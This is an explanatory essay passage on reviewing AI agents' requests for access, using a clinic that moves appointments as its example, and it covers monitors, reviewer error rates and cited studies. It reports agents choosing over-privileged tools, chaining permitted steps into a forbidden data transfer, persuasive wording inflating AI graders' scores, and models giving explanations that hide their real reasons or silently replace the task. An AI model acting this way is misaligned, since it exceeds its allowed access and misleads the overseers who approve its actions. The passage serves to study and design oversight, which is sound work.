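1. **Does the step fail without the access?** The reviewer runs the step on a copy of the clinic's data, with the access withheld. If the assistant finds the 40 email addresses in the diary, it doesn't need the contacts at all.
2. **Is there a narrower route?** The reviewer looks through the available tools for one that reveals less, such as one that opens a single conversation instead of the whole mailbox.
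3. **Do similar plans ask for it?** The reviewer compares the plan with other plans for moving appointments, as Google compared apps with their peers.
4. **Does the execution log match the declaration?** The reviewer compares what the assistant opened and sent with what the entry allowed.

Agents can often work without the extra access. When Zhang and colleagues gave models a list of exactly the tools each task needed, the models still called 95% of them and almost nothing else. Slightly longer lists worked less well because the models used the extra tools roughly in proportion to how many there were. Requesting a few extra tools to be safe can therefore lead an agent to use tools it doesn't need.

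The reviewer should answer the question about narrower routes independently, because agents often pass over those routes. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that many widely used models choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and that some switch to the more powerful tool after a temporary fault. An assistant might honestly write that reading single conversations "failed" when the mail server had only been busy for a moment, so the reviewer should try the narrower route again. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, where six agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. *FORTIS* (2026) found the same tendency across model families in ordinary conditions, with nobody trying to mislead the agent.

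Comparison with similar plans is the weakest of the four checks. Google's peer groups missed excessive permission requests that were common among an app's competitors, and AI models may share more such requests than developers do. In *OverAct*, the unneeded tools that two models called overlapped by 76% on average (the number both called divided by the number either called). If most assistants ask for the whole mailbox, the request will look normal. The overlap also makes Drexler's hope for diverse, independent evaluators less likely to be met, at least where one AI model reviews another.

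Users' past decisions could provide a different comparison. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a system that predicts whether a user would grant a permission, partly from other users' choices. Its high-confidence predictions were right 94.4% of the time, and its predictions for users with no history were right 66.9% of the time. But the system predicts what people would allow, and the study found that people still give agents too many permissions.

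The check on the log needs a record made by the system, not the assistant's own account. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records every action and tracks which data each file came from. It addresses the problem that a series of permitted steps can add up to something the user has forbidden. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both approved, so only the file's history shows the problem. The clinic's assistant could do the same by attaching a list of all 40 patients to a message for one of them.

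The monitor caught 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms in 5 of 120 harmless cases. When it could block actions, one agent carried out a forbidden action in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and finished 100 legitimate tasks instead of 104. But when some records were missing, the monitor caught only 64% of the violations that built up over several steps, compared with 86% when it had them all.

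For steps that the clinic can't undo, such as sending an email, the comparison has to happen just before the assistant acts, because a log that someone reads the next day is too late to stop them.

### How many refusals would be wrong

Even a fairly accurate reviewer would make many mistakes if most requests were sound. Suppose the assistants in a group of clinics make 10,000 requests for access, of which 10% are over-requests. A reviewer who catches 80% of the over-requests refuses 800 and misses 200. If the reviewer also refuses 5% of the 9,000 sound requests, that adds 450 wrong refusals, which is 36% of the 1,250 total. All these rates are illustrative, and only the share of over-requests varies in the table.

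| Over-requests | Caught | Missed | Sound requests refused | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,400 | 600 | 350 | 13% |
| 10% | 800 | 200 | 450 | 36% |
| 2% | 160 | 40 | 490 | 75% |

If the rule works, refusals could therefore become less reliable. If assistants learned to drop unneeded requests before review, the clinics would move down the table, and most refusals would be wrong even though the reviewer was as careful as before. It might then be better to check only a sample of the requests, or those that could do the most harm.

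The chance of a wrongful refusal also grows with the number of requests in a plan. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of sound requests, and the errors are independent, a plan with three sound requests has a 14% chance of losing at least one, and a plan with ten has a 40% chance. Refusing one request can stop a plan if later steps depend on it, so the entry's statement of what is lost would help the reviewer decide which refusals to double-check.

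Measured error rates for AI systems that do similar work are no better. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested models that read the description of an office task and chose which of 15 permissions to grant. On 100 test tasks, a small model trained for the job withheld a necessary permission on 21% and granted an unnecessary one on 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, withheld a necessary permission on 11% and granted an unnecessary one on 42%. Neither model met the threshold Noyan had set in advance for a usable system, which was to withhold necessary permissions on fewer than 10% of tasks.

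These figures are shares of tasks, not of single requests, so they can't directly replace the 5% in the example. The models also saw only the task description, so a reviewer with a full entry and a way to test it might do better.

### Where the comparison with app developers breaks down

Paperwork may have discouraged some developers from requesting SMS access, but an AI model can write a fluent justification in seconds, for a bad request as easily as for a good one. Writing one would take too little effort to deter any request, so the reviewer alone would have to tell the bad requests from the good ones.

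A persuasive reason may also sway an AI reviewer. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 AI models as graders of answers to six standard sets of maths problems. When the researchers added persuasive language to wrong answers, all 14 were susceptible and often gave inflated scores, even though the wording had no bearing on whether the maths was right. Judging a request for access leaves more room for opinion than grading maths does, so a reviewer might be at least as easy to sway.

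A developer usually knows why an app requests a permission, even if they hide the reason in the declaration, but a model's stated reason may not describe what led to its request. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the factors that caused a decision and correctly describes how they worked together. A model can write logically correct steps that did not influence its choice.

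Several experiments have found such gaps:

- *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) gave eight models documents that contradicted what they had learned in training, and asked them 200 factual questions. Three of the models produced internal reasoning before they answered. That reasoning tracked their decisions better than the explanations they wrote for users.
- *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models would stay faithful to sources that they had reason to oppose. In 65% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it.
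- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested models' explanations in ordinary use, without planting clues for them to follow. Some left out important parts of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted what the model did.

None of these experiments involved requests for access. If the results carry over, the clinic's assistant might ask for the whole mailbox only because similar tasks usually involve one, and afterward come up with the justification that some patients start a new email instead of replying.

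That may not matter for most of the review. The reviewer can check whether patients start new emails, whatever made the assistant ask. The assistant's motive matters if it would use the mailbox for some other purpose, because the stated reason can be true and still hide that purpose. A reviewer can't rule that out by reading the entry, but limiting the access to 40 conversations reduces the possible harm. The reviewer should also see the clinic's original request. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* points out that Claude's reasoning looked responsible, and that only the original instruction revealed that the model had replaced the task with one of its own.

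Finally, a plan may change within minutes, while an app stays the same between updates. Suppose nine of the 40 patients have no email address, so the assistant proposes texting them instead. If every such change needs a new approval, the clinic will face frequent prompts again. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files.

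The clinic could avoid some prompts by approving likely changes in advance, such as access to phone numbers for any of the 40 patients without an email address. Any other change would need a new entry. The clinic would also need a way to withdraw access mid-task, which few systems allow. Michael and Roesner found six research systems that clearly let users change permissions later, but two of them allow it only between sessions.

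### Should the reviewer see the planner's reasons?

The best argument for showing the reasons is that the reviewer can use them to decide what to test. A reviewer who hadn't seen the line about patients who start a new email might refuse access to the whole mailbox and not arrange for anyone to forward those messages. Reasons also help with unusual requests, which can look suspicious until someone explains them. Fixed reason codes like Apple's would remove the persuasive prose, but no list could cover every task that people give an agent. Drexler goes further and writes that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". That filter is less useful now that a good explanation takes little effort to write.

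The argument against requiring a justification is that it may sway the reviewer more than it informs them. People approved more permission requests from Android apps that gave a reason, but a more precise reason had no detectable effect on their decisions. The results from the maths graders suggest that AI reviewers have a similar weakness.

Reviewers can also improve without seeing any reasons. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse agents' actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the actions that broke the instructions. Volunteers who saw the instructions, the exact action and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. Another display, which used the same facts but spelled out the combined effect of the steps, lowered this to 24%, though the difference between 32.5% and 24% could be due to chance.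 None of these facts came from the agent's account. Approvals of legitimate actions fell from 92% with the ordinary prompt to 86% with the display that spelled out the combined effect, so better information didn't prevent false rejections.

An agent's reasons may do less harm when the reviewer can also see facts supplied by the system. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), 15 AI models refused far more harmful actions when they saw such facts than when they saw only the agent's description. Adding the agent's explanation to the facts made almost no difference.

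As a compromise, the reviewer could decide first from the clinic's request, the exact access and the results of the four checks, and read the assistant's reason only before refusing. A persuasive reason could then affect only requests that had already failed. In the illustrative example, the reviewer would look again at 1,250 requests. If reading the reasons led the reviewer to approve 300 of the 450 sound requests and 80 of the 800 over-requests, 17% of the remaining refusals would be wrong, instead of 36%. A clinic might accept those 80 mistakes if they exposed a few extra phone numbers, but not if they gave access to a mailbox full of test results.
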